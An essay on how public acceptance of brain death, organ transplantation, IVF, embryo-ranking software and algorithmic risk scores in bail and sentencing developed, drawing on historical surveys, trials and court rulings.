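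The World Medical Association debated the same problem in Sydney that month and could not agree on a precise definition. Delegates discussed research in Edinburgh in which four of five patients with flat EEGs had later recovered, though these were cases of poisoning, which the Harvard tests excluded. There was more agreement about who should decide. Time magazine reported that August that both groups thought at least two doctors should make the decision together, none of them from the transplant team. A surgeon whose own patient is dying has a motive to find the donor dead, so someone without that motive had to decide. Public trust in brain death has depended on this separation of roles as well as on the tests.

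### What drove the redefinition

Doctors were already discussing the definition of death before heart transplants began, so the new definition was not simply a response to surgeons' need for hearts. The British kidney surgeon Michael Woodruff warned in 1964 that knowing a patient was waiting for a kidney would influence decisions about the donor's death. Beecher proposed his committee in October 1967, two months before the Cape Town heart transplant, and told the dean that every major hospital had patients "stacked up waiting for suitable donors". MacDonald concludes that heart transplants dramatically raised the stakes in a discussion that had already begun.

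Another account attributes the new definition to machines. Ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had died, and the EEG allowed doctors to identify these patients. Mita Giacomini disputes this account in *A change of heart and a change of mind?* (1997), a study of the committee's files and earlier medical literature. She found that researchers argued and negotiated over the features of brain death throughout the 1960s, and that transplant interests, perhaps kidney more than heart, particularly influenced the final criteria. The historian Gary Belkin disagrees with her, arguing that Beecher was mainly troubled by the use of intensive care on people with no prospect of recovery, a problem that would have existed without transplantation.

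The committee cited both the burden that such patients placed on themselves, their families and hospitals, and the controversy over obtaining organs. Beecher's remark to the dean makes it hard to believe that organs were an afterthought. But neither reason required doctors to call these patients dead. Doctors could have said that the patients were alive but that it was permissible to stop treatment, or even to take their organs with prior consent. Countries with the same machines reached different conclusions. American states wrote brain death into law in the years after the Harvard report, while Denmark did not do so until 1990 and Japan not until 1997.

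### What the surveys recorded

In 1968 Hardy told colleagues that it might take a while to persuade parts of the public that heart transplantation was morally permissible, Time reported. By 1993, when the main national survey series began, 93.5% of American adults supported organ donation in general.

The US Health Resources and Services Administration's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025) reports all five surveys. The main question was whether respondents were for or against organ donation, and how strongly. The latest survey had 10,008 respondents.

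| Share of US adults (%) | 1993 | 2005 | 2012 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support organ donation | 93.5 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| Payment would make their own donation more likely | 12.0 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 41.3 |
| Support presumed consent | – | 41.9 | 51.1 | 56.3 | 53.3 |
| Would donate their hands | – | – | 80.3 | 64.0 | 63.6 |

Support was already so high in 1993 that it had little room to rise. If transplantation changed American opinion, most of the change came before this series began. The dip in 2019 may be an effect of the survey method, because that was the first survey to include people who answered online. Willingness to donate one's hands fell by 16 points at the same time and then stayed near that level, which looks more like an effect of the new method than a real change in opinion. People may find it easier to admit reluctance online than to an interviewer.

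The payment figures are harder to dismiss because they rose across the three surveys held entirely by telephone, and again between the two that used both methods. But the question was whether money would make people more likely to donate, and someone can answer yes while thinking it wrong to pay donors. The trend suggests that the taboo on selling organs may have weakened, but to show this, HRSA would need to ask whether payment is acceptable.

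Behaviour also changed while approval changed little. The Uniform Law Commission's *Real World Impact of Our Acts* explains that the 1968 Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model law for the American states, first allowed people to donate their organs after death by signing a simple document. American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation* reports that the share of Americans who had given permission on a driving licence or donor card rose from 28% in 1993 to 53% in 2005. Support for donation was practically the same in both years, so using permissions to measure moral opinion would have wrongly suggested a large shift.

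Denmark is the best candidate for a real reversal. It was the last country in Europe to adopt brain death as a legal criterion, after years of public argument. *From motivation to acceptability* (Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues, 2016) reports a telephone survey of 1,195 Danes in December 2014. Asked "What is your general attitude towards organ donation and transplantation?", 91.9% were positive or very positive. Health authorities had asked the same question in 1995, 2001 and 2006, and approval grew over the series. But the first of those surveys came five years after the law, so the series cannot show whether opinion had started to change before the law passed.

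Danes became more relaxed about some aspects of organ donation than others. Only 5.8% agreed that donors or their relatives could be motivated with money, and 58.6% opposed a system that treats everyone as a donor unless they opt out, as did most of those who were positive about donation. But 63.9% would require adults to register a choice. Nordfalk and colleagues conclude that Danes care most about deciding for themselves. As in the Dutch debate described earlier, people accepted the technology but kept an older principle about who controls the body.

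In **Japan**, a bad start to heart transplantation had effects that lasted for decades. A surgeon in Sapporo performed the country's first heart transplant in 1968, before it had an official standard for brain death, and some people believed that removing the heart had been murder. When doctors took a kidney and pancreas from a brain-dead donor in 1984, a patients' rights group filed a murder charge. The 1997 law accepted brain death only if the patient had agreed in writing both to donate and to be declared dead by that standard, and in practice families could still refuse.

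In January 2002, Sato, Akabayashi and Kai asked Japanese people when they had formed their present opinion on the issue (*Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*, 2005). Of the respondents, 29.2% named the period around the law, 21.4% named the period around the first transplants under it, in 1999, and 30.1% were still undecided. Many people seem to have waited for the state to act or for surgeons to succeed before making up their minds. However, the answers depend on memory, only about a third of those sampled returned the questionnaire, and the question didn't cover which opinion people formed. Newspaper, broadcaster and government polls from the 1980s and 1990s show that as undecided people took sides, opposition to transplants from brain-dead donors grew along with support, though by less.

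England changed its law in May 2020 so that adults who have not recorded or expressed a decision count as having consented to organ donation, although families can still refuse. *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* (Boadu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) analysed twelve surveys of 19,011 people, held between 2015 and 2022. About 80% supported donation in principle both before and after the change. There was no sign of the quick rise in approval that Laurin found after new rules on smoking and water bottles came into force.

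One reason may be that many people hadn't noticed the change, since on average only 58% knew about it between 2018 and 2022. The question was also about donation itself, not the new form of consent, so people could have grown used to the opt-out system without affecting the result. The share who said they had registered a refusal rose after the law changed, by about 5% among white respondents and 15% among others. Under the new system, people who object to donation have a strong reason to register and those content to donate have no need to, so the rise need not mean that more people objected.

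### What people believe they are approving

People can support organ donation without accepting that brain-dead donors are dead. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* (Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues, 2021) covered 45 surveys. In most groups, around three-quarters of respondents accepted brain death as the death of the person, but most of those respondents were health workers or students. Only six of the 32 surveys about brain death covered the general public.

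In 2004, Siminoff and colleagues published a telephone survey of 1,351 Ohio residents, who heard descriptions of patients and said whether each was dead. Most (86.2%) said that a brain-dead patient was dead, but 57.2% said the same of a patient in a coma and 34.1% of one in a vegetative state, although both are legally and medically alive. Only a third knew that a brain-dead person is legally dead, and 33.5% were willing to donate the organs of patients they had classed as alive.

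Medical professionals can also be confused about what counts as death. In 1989, Youngner and colleagues interviewed 195 doctors and nurses in Cleveland who were likely to be involved in obtaining organs, and 58% did not consistently apply a coherent concept of death. The Institute of Medicine noted that physicians often talk as if brain death comes first and real death comes later, when the heart stops, and put the later time on the death certificate.

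HRSA's *2012 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Behaviors* (2013) reports that strong support for organ donation among Americans rose from 39.4% in 2005 to 48.8% in 2012, while the share who strongly disagreed that brain-dead people can recover fell from 45.3% to 34.3%. This suggests that people didn't come to approve of donation because they understood brain death, since approval and understanding should then have risen together. They may have been well informed about what transplants achieve but vague about where the organs come from. In both years, about 93% agreed that transplants give recipients extra years of healthy life.

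In the Danish survey, 12.7% were afraid of not really being dead when doctors removed their organs, and in a 2005 Canadian survey, 20% believed that doctors might declare death too early in order to get organs. The suspicion Woodruff described in 1964 thus persisted among a minority despite the safeguards against it.

### Whether the standard changed

Transplant medicine follows the dead donor rule, which allows surgeons to take vital organs only from someone who has already been declared dead. Officially, the Harvard committee redefined death instead of changing this rule, so the moral standard stayed the same and only its application changed. Many doctors seem to think this way. In a survey of American specialists in children's intensive care, 84% supported the rule.

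The public's answers don't fit this account well. In 2015, Nair-Collins and colleagues described an irreversibly comatose patient to 1,096 Americans and told them explicitly that removing the organs would cause the patient's death. Of the respondents, 71% agreed that it should be legal for patients to donate in this situation, and 76% of those generally willing to be donors said they would do so themselves. In a smaller Canadian survey by de Jong and colleagues, 49% said the rule should be abandoned, but the team recruited its 189 respondents at a public festival, so the figure is a poor guide to national opinion.

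Whether transplantation has weakened the rule against killing depends on what people thought before, and nobody seems to have put Nair-Collins's question to the public in 1966. Many people may already have believed that surgeons could take organs from a person who would never wake up, provided that the person had agreed. Windsor objected in 1968 because he feared that doctors had given up on Darvall too soon. Skowronski and colleagues find that people deciding about donation still worry more about the patient's prospects than about whether death is certain. In the Ohio survey, 43.3% described brain-dead patients as "as good as dead", a phrase that makes more sense if people care about the hope of recovery than if they care about death itself.

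The redefinition probably gave doctors and lawmakers a way to permit a new practice without repealing an old rule. Much of the public never learned the new definition and approved anyway, probably because donation saves lives and the donors had no future to lose. For those people, transplantation may have revealed a moral standard they already held but had never had to apply. The surveys cannot rule out habituation, but they show that a society can approve of a practice almost unanimously while disagreeing about, or not understanding, the principle meant to justify it.

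### Ranking patients by formula

Brain death settled who could give an organ. Someone also has to decide who receives it, and here transplantation involves delegation to a formula.

An early way of choosing between patients was to leave the decision to a committee. In the early 1960s, a centre in Seattle had enough artificial kidneys for only a few of the people who would die without one. Doctors first excluded those who were medically unsuitable. A panel of seven, most of them laypeople, then chose among the rest, considering factors such as a candidate's job, dependants and churchgoing. When *Life* magazine described the panel in 1962, critics were appalled that it was judging what people were worth. The shortage eased after 1972, when Congress extended public insurance to cover dialysis.

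Donated organs are still scarce, and many transplant systems now rank patients by score. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023) describes the American system for lungs, which gives each factor a fixed weight and uses the weighted factors to rank the waiting list. If a simplified score gave 60% of the weight to urgency and 40% to expected survival after the operation, each marked out of 100, a patient with 90 for urgency and 50 for survival would get 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. A patient with 60 for urgency and 80 for survival would get 68 and wait longer. If the two weights were swapped, the second patient would come first, with 72 points to 66. A committee no longer compares individual patients on matters such as churchgoing, but people still have to choose the weights.

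Of the four levels of delegation, a points formula that ranks patients for organs is closest to a machine deciding under human oversight. Doctors can decline an organ that is wrong for their patient, but they do not decide who is next on the list. The comparison with AI is imperfect because anyone can check the formula's arithmetic, while a system that learns from data may be much harder to inspect.

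The dispute over British livers shows that people can object to such a formula for ignoring long-term survival. Since 2018, the UK has offered many livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how long a patient would live over the next five years with and without a transplant, and ranks patients by the difference. A man of 65 who would live for one year without a new liver and four and a half with it would have a benefit of 3.5 years. A woman of 30 with a slower disease might live for three years without it and nearly all five with it, so her benefit would be just under two. The man would rank higher, even though the woman might live for another forty years with a transplant, because the score doesn't count anything after the fifth year.

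Critics of the score argue that the five-year limit disadvantages younger patients. Its defenders reply that the scheme is meant to gain the most years of life across the whole waiting list, and that predictions become less reliable further ahead. More accurate predictions for the first five years would not resolve this disagreement. A longer horizon would help the woman of 30, but older patients could then complain that the formula discriminated against them because of their age.

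American surveys give some evidence of which criteria people prefer. In 2025, 79.6% of respondents to HRSA's survey wanted organs to go to the patients with the most urgent need rather than to patients in the donor's local area, almost the same share as in 2019. Support was weaker for the idea closest to the British dispute. In 2012, 52.3% of Americans supported matching an organ's life expectancy to the recipient's, which would tend to send younger organs to younger people. But these questions were about the rules for allocating organs, and someone could favour urgency and still want a doctor, not a computer, to judge how urgent each case is.

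Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues did ask about the machine. They surveyed 172 British laypeople online in a pilot study, and *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* reports that 69.2% found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points either way. Participants also rated three uses of AI on a scale from 1 (perfectly acceptable) to 7 (totally unacceptable):

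| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.55 |
| Allocating resources | 2.99 |
| Allocating livers | 3.26 |

All three averages are on the accepting side of the midpoint, but people were more cautious the closer the machine's task came to choosing who gets a scarce organ. Someone who thought AI highly competent could reasonably be just as cautious, because a wrong diagnosis can be corrected, but a liver given to one patient can't then go to another.

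Part of the case for AI is that it predicts better. Most of the models proposed for predicting survival after a liver transplant were more accurate than the scoring systems in use. Other models predict how urgently a patient needs a liver or how many years of life a transplant would add. Choosing between those targets is a moral decision that accuracy can't settle. In a blog post with the same title as the study, Drezga-Kleiminger (2023) suggests that a system could take its values from an explicit list or infer them from past decisions. When the team tried ChatGPT on the task, its answers were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. For kidney exchanges, other researchers have tried to learn the weights from the public's judgements.

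A single small survey cannot show whether years of allocation by score have made people more willing to accept allocation by AI. Patients on a waiting list have good reason to learn how the ranking works, but most other people do not know the formula exists, so they cannot get used to it.

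## In vitro fertilisation

Doctors performing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) take eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them with sperm in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in the womb. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. The transplant surveys began too late to detect an early reversal of opinion, but American pollsters were asking about IVF within a fortnight of her birth. Writers often cite the answers as proof that people come to accept what once revolted them.

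### Did opinion turn?

In Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, Ronald Bailey gives the best-known account of how Americans came to accept IVF. He recounts that a 1969 Harris poll found a majority of Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". After a healthy girl was born, he writes, revulsion quickly gave way to approval, and a Gallup poll found 60% in favour. Medical Xpress (2017) reports a slower change, in which Americans' acceptance grew alongside use as people got used to the idea of doctors manipulating embryos. Bailey's account is closer to learning, since people saw that the procedure worked, while the slower change is habituation.

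The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group critical of human genetic modification, argues that there was no turnaround in public opinion, because the public reacted to Brown's birth with fascination and approval. It says commentators claim there was one to suggest that people will also get used to cloning and "designer babies". Bailey does predict that most people will accept the first healthy human clone, so both sides have a stake in how this history is told.

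The evidence for a sudden turn is weak because it compares answers to different questions. Someone could believe that IVF was against God's will and still think that a childless couple should be free to try it. The hostile answer from 1969 also does not show how people judged IVF when they saw it as a married couple's only chance of a child. Later accounts have made the comparison look stronger than it is. BioEdge (2025) quotes researchers who cite a "sharp turn in public opinion" and attribute the 1969 and 1978 results to "the same poll", although Harris conducted the 1969 poll and Gallup the 1978 one.

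Much of the recorded hostility before 1978 came from experts. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report to Congress that covered IVF, found that the most vocal critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the general public had not yet objected "in a concerted fashion". Chertman's *The Pursuit of Parenthood* also lists bioethicists, newspapers and the Nobel laureate James Watson among those who denounced IVF. The public's silence wasn't approval, and the 1972 report suggested that it might partly reflect a lack of understanding. But if the critics were mostly experts, the later change may have been more in whose views people heard than in what most people thought.

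Opposition also continued after the birth. *Use of in vitro fertilization*, a review of the ethical debate, includes the IVF pioneer John Biggers's memory of a public hearing in Virginia at which supporters and "pro-lifers" hurled insults at each other. Most Americans were already on one side, though that would have been hard to tell from the hearing.

British press coverage of IVF was friendlier than the story of revulsion suggests. *Looking into the Test Tube* (Dow, 2019) found that British news in 1978 mainly presented IVF as an answer to infertility and a way for ordinary married couples to have babies. Six weeks after the birth, a prime-time television documentary showed Louise as a healthy, normal baby. Its producer, Peter Williams, told Dow that he had wanted to help the public understand IVF and so accept it. Dow has no data on how viewers responded, and the film can't explain the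 first American polls, which ended a month before it was shown.

### The polls of August 1978

Gallup interviewed Americans from 4 to 7 August, starting ten days after the birth. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, Gallup's retrospective on the survey, reports that 60% of the 2,684 adults sampled favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it, although the results printed in 1978 put opposition at 27%. If they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one, 53% said they would undergo the procedure themselves and 36% said they would not.

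The question on approval was unusual because it supplied a reason for each answer. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a set of papers for the US government, reprints it in full. Interviewers first described what the doctor had done. They then explained that some people opposed the operation because they felt it was "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child they otherwise couldn't have. Respondents chose the view closer to their own. The reason for approving was therefore a concrete benefit to a sympathetic couple, while people worried about birth defects or discarded embryos had to choose between two views that didn't mention their concern.

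In a Harris survey of 1,501 American women, held on 4 to 6 August and reprinted in the same volume, 52% approved of the procedure by which Brown's mother had conceived, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. But 85% of the same women thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. So at least 33% wanted couples to have access without having said that they approved. If describing the procedure differently could change the answers this much within one interview, the difference between "against God's will" in 1969 and 60% approval in 1978 may be due as much to the questions as to the nine years between them.

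The women's approval was also conditional. Only 22% would have made IVF available to single women who were unable to have children, and 11% to "lesbians or homosexuals". On safety, 63% would have prohibited the procedure until further tests had established its effect on birth defects. Since 85% wanted infertile married couples to have IVF, at least 48% must have wanted this but only after the tests. Evidence could remove these women's objection, so as healthy babies were born, they could come to accept immediate use without changing their principles.

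Other objections were harder to answer with evidence. In one of the Ethics Advisory Board's papers, the ethicist LeRoy Walters ranked the issues in the ethical literature on IVF by how often they came up. Risk to the child came first, followed by the moral status of the embryo. A healthy birth bears on the risk to the child but doesn't settle the embryo's moral status. Two critics whom Walters cites, André Hellegers and Richard McCormick, pointed out that about 200 transferred embryos had been lost before the one that became Louise Brown.

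Harris also asked whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but the one they meant to implant. Of the women, 45% said yes and 40% said no. Among Catholics, 39% said yes and 48% said no.

These surveys make habituation an unlikely explanation for the early majority support, because there was only one IVF baby in the world and people had not had time to get used to IVF. Some people may have changed their minds on hearing that the baby was healthy, and others may have approved as soon as they learned what the procedure was for. Gallup found 75% support among people who could explain the operation correctly and 53% among those who could not. But the first group was also better educated, and support ranged from 30% among people with a grade-school education to 74% among those who had been to college, so it is hard to separate understanding of IVF from other differences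 that go with education.

### Fourteen Australian polls

Australia has a better record of what happened next. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) brings together 14 national surveys of about 1,000 people each, conducted from July 1981 to November 2001. In every survey, respondents said whether they approved of the "test-tube baby method or IVF program" for helping married couples who couldn't have children. The series began three years after Brown's birth, and the question's wording included a sympathetic purpose.

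Approval of IVF was already 77% in 1981. It fell by eight percentage points the following year, which Kovacs and colleagues suggest may have been a reaction to publicity about discarded embryos and other controversies. By 2001 it had reached 86%. They describe the rise after the dip as steady. But approval averaged 74.8% from July 1982 to January 1997, slightly below the 1981 level, and 85.6% in the 2000 and 2001 surveys, so either the recovery was slow or much of the gain came late.

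By the end of the period, nearly two in every 100 Australian babies were conceived by IVF. More people knew a family with an IVF child, and more evidence had accumulated that the children were healthy. Habituation and learning both predict a rise under those conditions, so the trend for married couples can't separate them. The surveys on other uses are more informative:

| Use | Earlier approval | Later approval |
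|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |
| Surrogacy, payment not mentioned | 32% (1982) | – |
| Unpaid ("altruistic") surrogacy | – | 53% (1993) |
| Paid ("commercial") surrogacy | – | 30% (1993) |

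Approval of embryo donation rose by 20 points between the two surveys, while the undecided group shrank from 25% to 5% and disapproval stayed at 30%. The overall figures therefore provide no evidence that opponents changed their minds. It seems more likely that undecided people came to approve, as many Japanese respondents did after the first legal transplants from brain-dead donors.

Approval figures for single and lesbian women rose quickly, though majorities still disapproved in 2000. Living with IVF was probably not the main cause. Donor insemination is older and simpler than IVF and doesn't require it, and views on homosexuality and unmarried mothers were changing for other reasons. Someone who stopped thinking that lesbians made unfit parents would have approved of their using donor sperm even if she had never heard of IVF.

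Surrogacy seems to be the exception, but that depends on which figures are compared. Kovacs and colleagues compare the 32% who approved of surrogacy in 1982 with the 30% who approved of commercial surrogacy in 1993 and find no significant change. The 1982 question described a woman who would carry another couple's embryo and hand over the baby, and did not mention money. If most respondents had imagined her doing it as a favour, the proper comparison is with altruistic surrogacy, for which approval rose by 21 points, and there is no earlier figure for commercial surrogacy. The 1993 survey does clearly show the effect of payment, since 30% approved and 59% disapproved of surrogacy with pay, compared with 53% and 36% without it.

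### What the accepted uses have in common

In the one use that didn't gain approval, people seem to object to paying a woman to bear a child and give it up, rather than to payment in general. The approved uses also involved money. IVF clinics charge for treatment, and the Australian question on donor sperm for single women specified that the women would pay the associated costs. Danes held a similar view of organ donation, which nearly everyone supported but very few wanted to encourage with money.

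Approval also depends on the purpose of the treatment. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Favor Surrogacy, but Not for Convenience, Survey Finds* reports a 1987 American poll of 1,002 adults. Only 15% approved of surrogacy in all circumstances, while another 43% thought a married woman should use a surrogate only in certain circumstances. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed surrogacy for convenience, although the medical procedure would be the same whether a woman could not carry a child or preferred not to.

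Sex selection is the clearest case of a use of IVF that became less acceptable. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* compares national surveys from 2007 and 2016. About two-thirds of Australians disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex in both years, but the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. Approval rose from 6% to 9%, a change small enough to be sampling error.

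Opposition to sex selection hardened while IVF for infertility was an ordinary treatment. If people had merely grown used to embryos in laboratories, they should have become more comfortable with sex selection, which uses the same laboratories and embryos. Most people seem to judge IVF by its purpose. Most accept helping someone to have a child she could not otherwise have, and the group of people entitled to that help has widened. Fewer accept choosing which child to have. A defender of habituation could reply that few Australians had any contact with sex selection or paid surrogacy, and so had no chance to get used to them. That may be right, but it would still mean that familiarity with IVF does not by itself make people comfortable with everything the technique makes possible.

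### Approving of IVF, divided about embryos

In May 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable and 10% that it was morally wrong. *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that Gallup's annual survey of moral values had not included IVF before, and that only birth control, at 90%, ranked higher. Even among people who attend religious services weekly, 63% found IVF acceptable.

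That is 22 points above the 60% of 1978, but the figures are not directly comparable because the new question was about morality and offered no ready-made reasons. Generational change could explain part of the gain. In 1978, 71% of people aged 18 to 29 favoured IVF, against 47% of those aged 50 and over. By 2024 almost all of the older group had died, and the younger group had reached its mid-sixties to mid-seventies. If everyone had kept their 1978 opinion and later generations had resembled the younger group, approval would still have risen to about 71%.

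Opinion on the embryos has barely moved. In the same Gallup survey, 49% thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF and 43% thought it wrong. In 1978, Harris had found American women split 45% to 40%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Harris asked only women, and asked what doctors should be allowed to do. Still, after 46 years and more than a million American IVF births, there is little sign that familiarity has reconciled people to this part of the treatment. As Walters's list would lead one to expect, experience has answered the question about risk to the child but not the question about the embryo.

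In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court forced people to consider the two judgements together when it ruled that frozen embryos count as children under state law. Clinics stopped treatment for fear of liability. Within weeks, legislators granted IVF providers immunity, but Cromer points out in *Embryo Personhood's IVF Problem* that they left in place the clause of the state constitution on which the court had relied. Four months after the ruling, the Southern Baptist Convention voted to oppose IVF.

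Cromer reports a 2024 survey by the research institute PRRI in which 85% of Americans opposed laws banning IVF and 39% supported laws declaring that human life begins at fertilisation, so at least 24% held both views. Majorities of white evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Protestants and Latter-day Saints held both. The two views are consistent if clinics create only the embryos they will transfer, but American clinics commonly create extra embryos and freeze them. Many people may therefore approve of a form of IVF that differs from the one in use.

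Others have no firm view. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) surveyed 1,088 adults in June 2024 and offered a neutral answer. A quarter favoured making it illegal to destroy IVF embryos, about a third opposed this, and four in ten chose neither. Gallup's even split on the morality of destroying embryos may therefore include many people who lean one way only when an interviewer asks them to. Verasight's *Most Americans know IVF success depends on age and health* (2025) polled 1,000 people in November 2025, and 32% chose the answer "I don't know anything about IVF". A large minority have had very little exposure to IVF, even though they live in a country where it is routine.

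### Software that ranks embryos

The judgements so far have been about a procedure that people carry out. IVF also includes a decision that clinics have begun to delegate, which is choosing the embryo to transfer first when a patient has several. Traditionally, an embryologist grades the embryos by their appearance after about five days, when each has roughly a hundred cells. Embryos that aren't transferred may be frozen for later attempts or discarded.

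iDAScore, a commercial system, does the grading from video. A camera in the incubator photographs each embryo at short intervals as it develops. A neural network, trained on recordings of earlier embryos whose outcomes were known, then gives each one a score that reflects its chance of leading to a pregnancy. If the embryologist consults the scores and chooses, a human is deciding with AI advice. If the clinic simply transfers the embryo with the top score unless someone sees a problem, the arrangement is closer to AI deciding under human oversight. A patient may not know which of the two her clinic practises.

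Peter Illingworth and colleagues tested the system in a randomised trial of 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. For half the patients, iDAScore's ranking determined which embryo to transfer, and for the other half, embryologists chose by the standard visual method. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the software and 48.2% with the embryologists.

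The trial was meant to show that the software was not meaningfully worse, which the researchers had defined beforehand as no more than 5 percentage points worse. The observed shortfall was 1.7 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better. Because that range included shortfalls of more than 5 points, the trial did not establish that the software was as good, nor did it establish that it was worse. The software was clearly faster, as assessing a patient's embryos took about 21 seconds with iDAScore and about 208 seconds by hand.

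A patient who would let software choose the embryo only if it improved her chance of having a baby gets no support from this trial. The case for delegation would have to rest on saving about three minutes of an embryologist's time or on consistency between clinics, which would benefit the clinic first and the patient only indirectly. Patients might reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

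The trial is also weak evidence of what patients find acceptable. Everyone in it had agreed that software might choose their embryo, which shows that some patients accept this, but people who disliked the idea could decline to take part. A patient could also agree to enter a supervised study without thinking it acceptable for clinics to delegate the choice routinely. A useful survey would describe both arrangements to patients before treatment, ask about each, and ask again after the result. A patient whose transfer failed might want to know who had chosen the embryo, and might judge the same arrangement differently after learning that software had.

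There is more evidence about software that ranks embryos by their genes. Such software adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate traits such as a future child's risk of disease or likely educational attainment. The Genetic Literacy Project reports a survey, published in *Science*, that asked Americans to imagine receiving free fertility treatment and a free test of which embryo would have the best chance of getting into a top college. About 40% said they were more likely than not to use the test to choose an embryo. The survey measured willingness to use a free service, which some people would do while regretting that it existed. In the scenario, parents also still make the choice, with the software's ranking serving only as advice.

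The same team wrote the passage that BioEdge quotes about a sharp turn in opinion on IVF, and cited that turn as a reason to expect that embryo ranking could also become normal quickly. The precedent supports a narrower forecast, that people could quickly accept ranking embryos by their chance of producing a pregnancy. This kind of ranking helps remedy childlessness, the purpose for which Americans accepted IVF almost at once. Ranking embryos by likely academic success is closer to choosing a child's sex, which Australians came to oppose more strongly after decades of IVF.

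## Algorithms in bail, sentencing and parole

A defendant usually can't refuse a risk score, whereas an IVF patient can refuse to let software rank her embryos. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or break the law again, based on what earlier defendants with similar records did. American judges consult risk scores when they sentence defendants and when they set bail, which determines whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Parole boards, like Louisiana's, consult them on early release. Virginia introduced a score for sentencing in 2003, so researchers have had time to study how judges respond to risk scores.

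### How a score is made and used

Most risk scores are simple enough to work out by hand. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use at the bail stage, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record. *Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2020) lists the points.

Suppose the police arrest a man of 22 for shoplifting. He is already awaiting trial on another charge, has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime), and missed one court hearing last year. His points are:

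| Fact about him | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

If the police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points for a new arrest and a score of 4. The pending charge matters even more, although no court has convicted him of it. Without that charge, he would have scored 3.

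PSA scores don't come with a recommendation, so each local court system first draws up a table that matches scores to conditions of release (APPR, *How the PSA Works*). Two counties could therefore release the same man on different terms. The judge can depart from the table and makes the final decision. This is a human decision with AI advice, but only in a loose sense of "AI". *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found only one risk tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

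Studies of six bail tools, including the PSA, put their accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called the area under the curve. A value of 0.7 means that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended would have a higher risk score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even with a much better tool, officials would still have to decide how much risk justifies jail. If they set the threshold lower, they release fewer people who go on to commit crimes but jail more people who would not have.

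Risk scores are now common in American courts. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, and that courts carry out hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs summarises a national survey in which a large majority of states required risk assessments at some stage. COMPAS, the most disputed tool, is much less widely used for bail. *National Tools*, a count of bail tools, lists it in 11 counties with a total of 4.3 million people, compared with 56.3 million in the places that use the PSA.

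### What the courts allowed

The company that sells COMPAS discloses little about how it works. A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sending him to prison, and Loomis argued that this use of the score violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine the sentence, and it required the report containing the score to include written warnings about its weaknesses.

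The court therefore accepted AI only as advice to a human who makes the decision. It is hard to check whether judges keep to that limit. One judge may settle on a sentence before glancing at the score, while another starts from the score and looks for reasons to agree with it, and both can truthfully write that they considered other factors.

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports that many lawyers objected to the ruling because it let companies keep their methods secret from the defendants they affect. The paper also cites a *Harvard Law Review* argument that such rulings lead judges to think the tools are reliable. If so, a ruling about what is lawful could make judges more willing to depend on scores, even though it contains no new evidence about their accuracy.

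The other dispute over COMPAS was about race. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high risk far more often than white people. The company replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both. Both statements can be true. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of every 100 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
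|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 80 |
| Of those, people labelled high risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (10%) |

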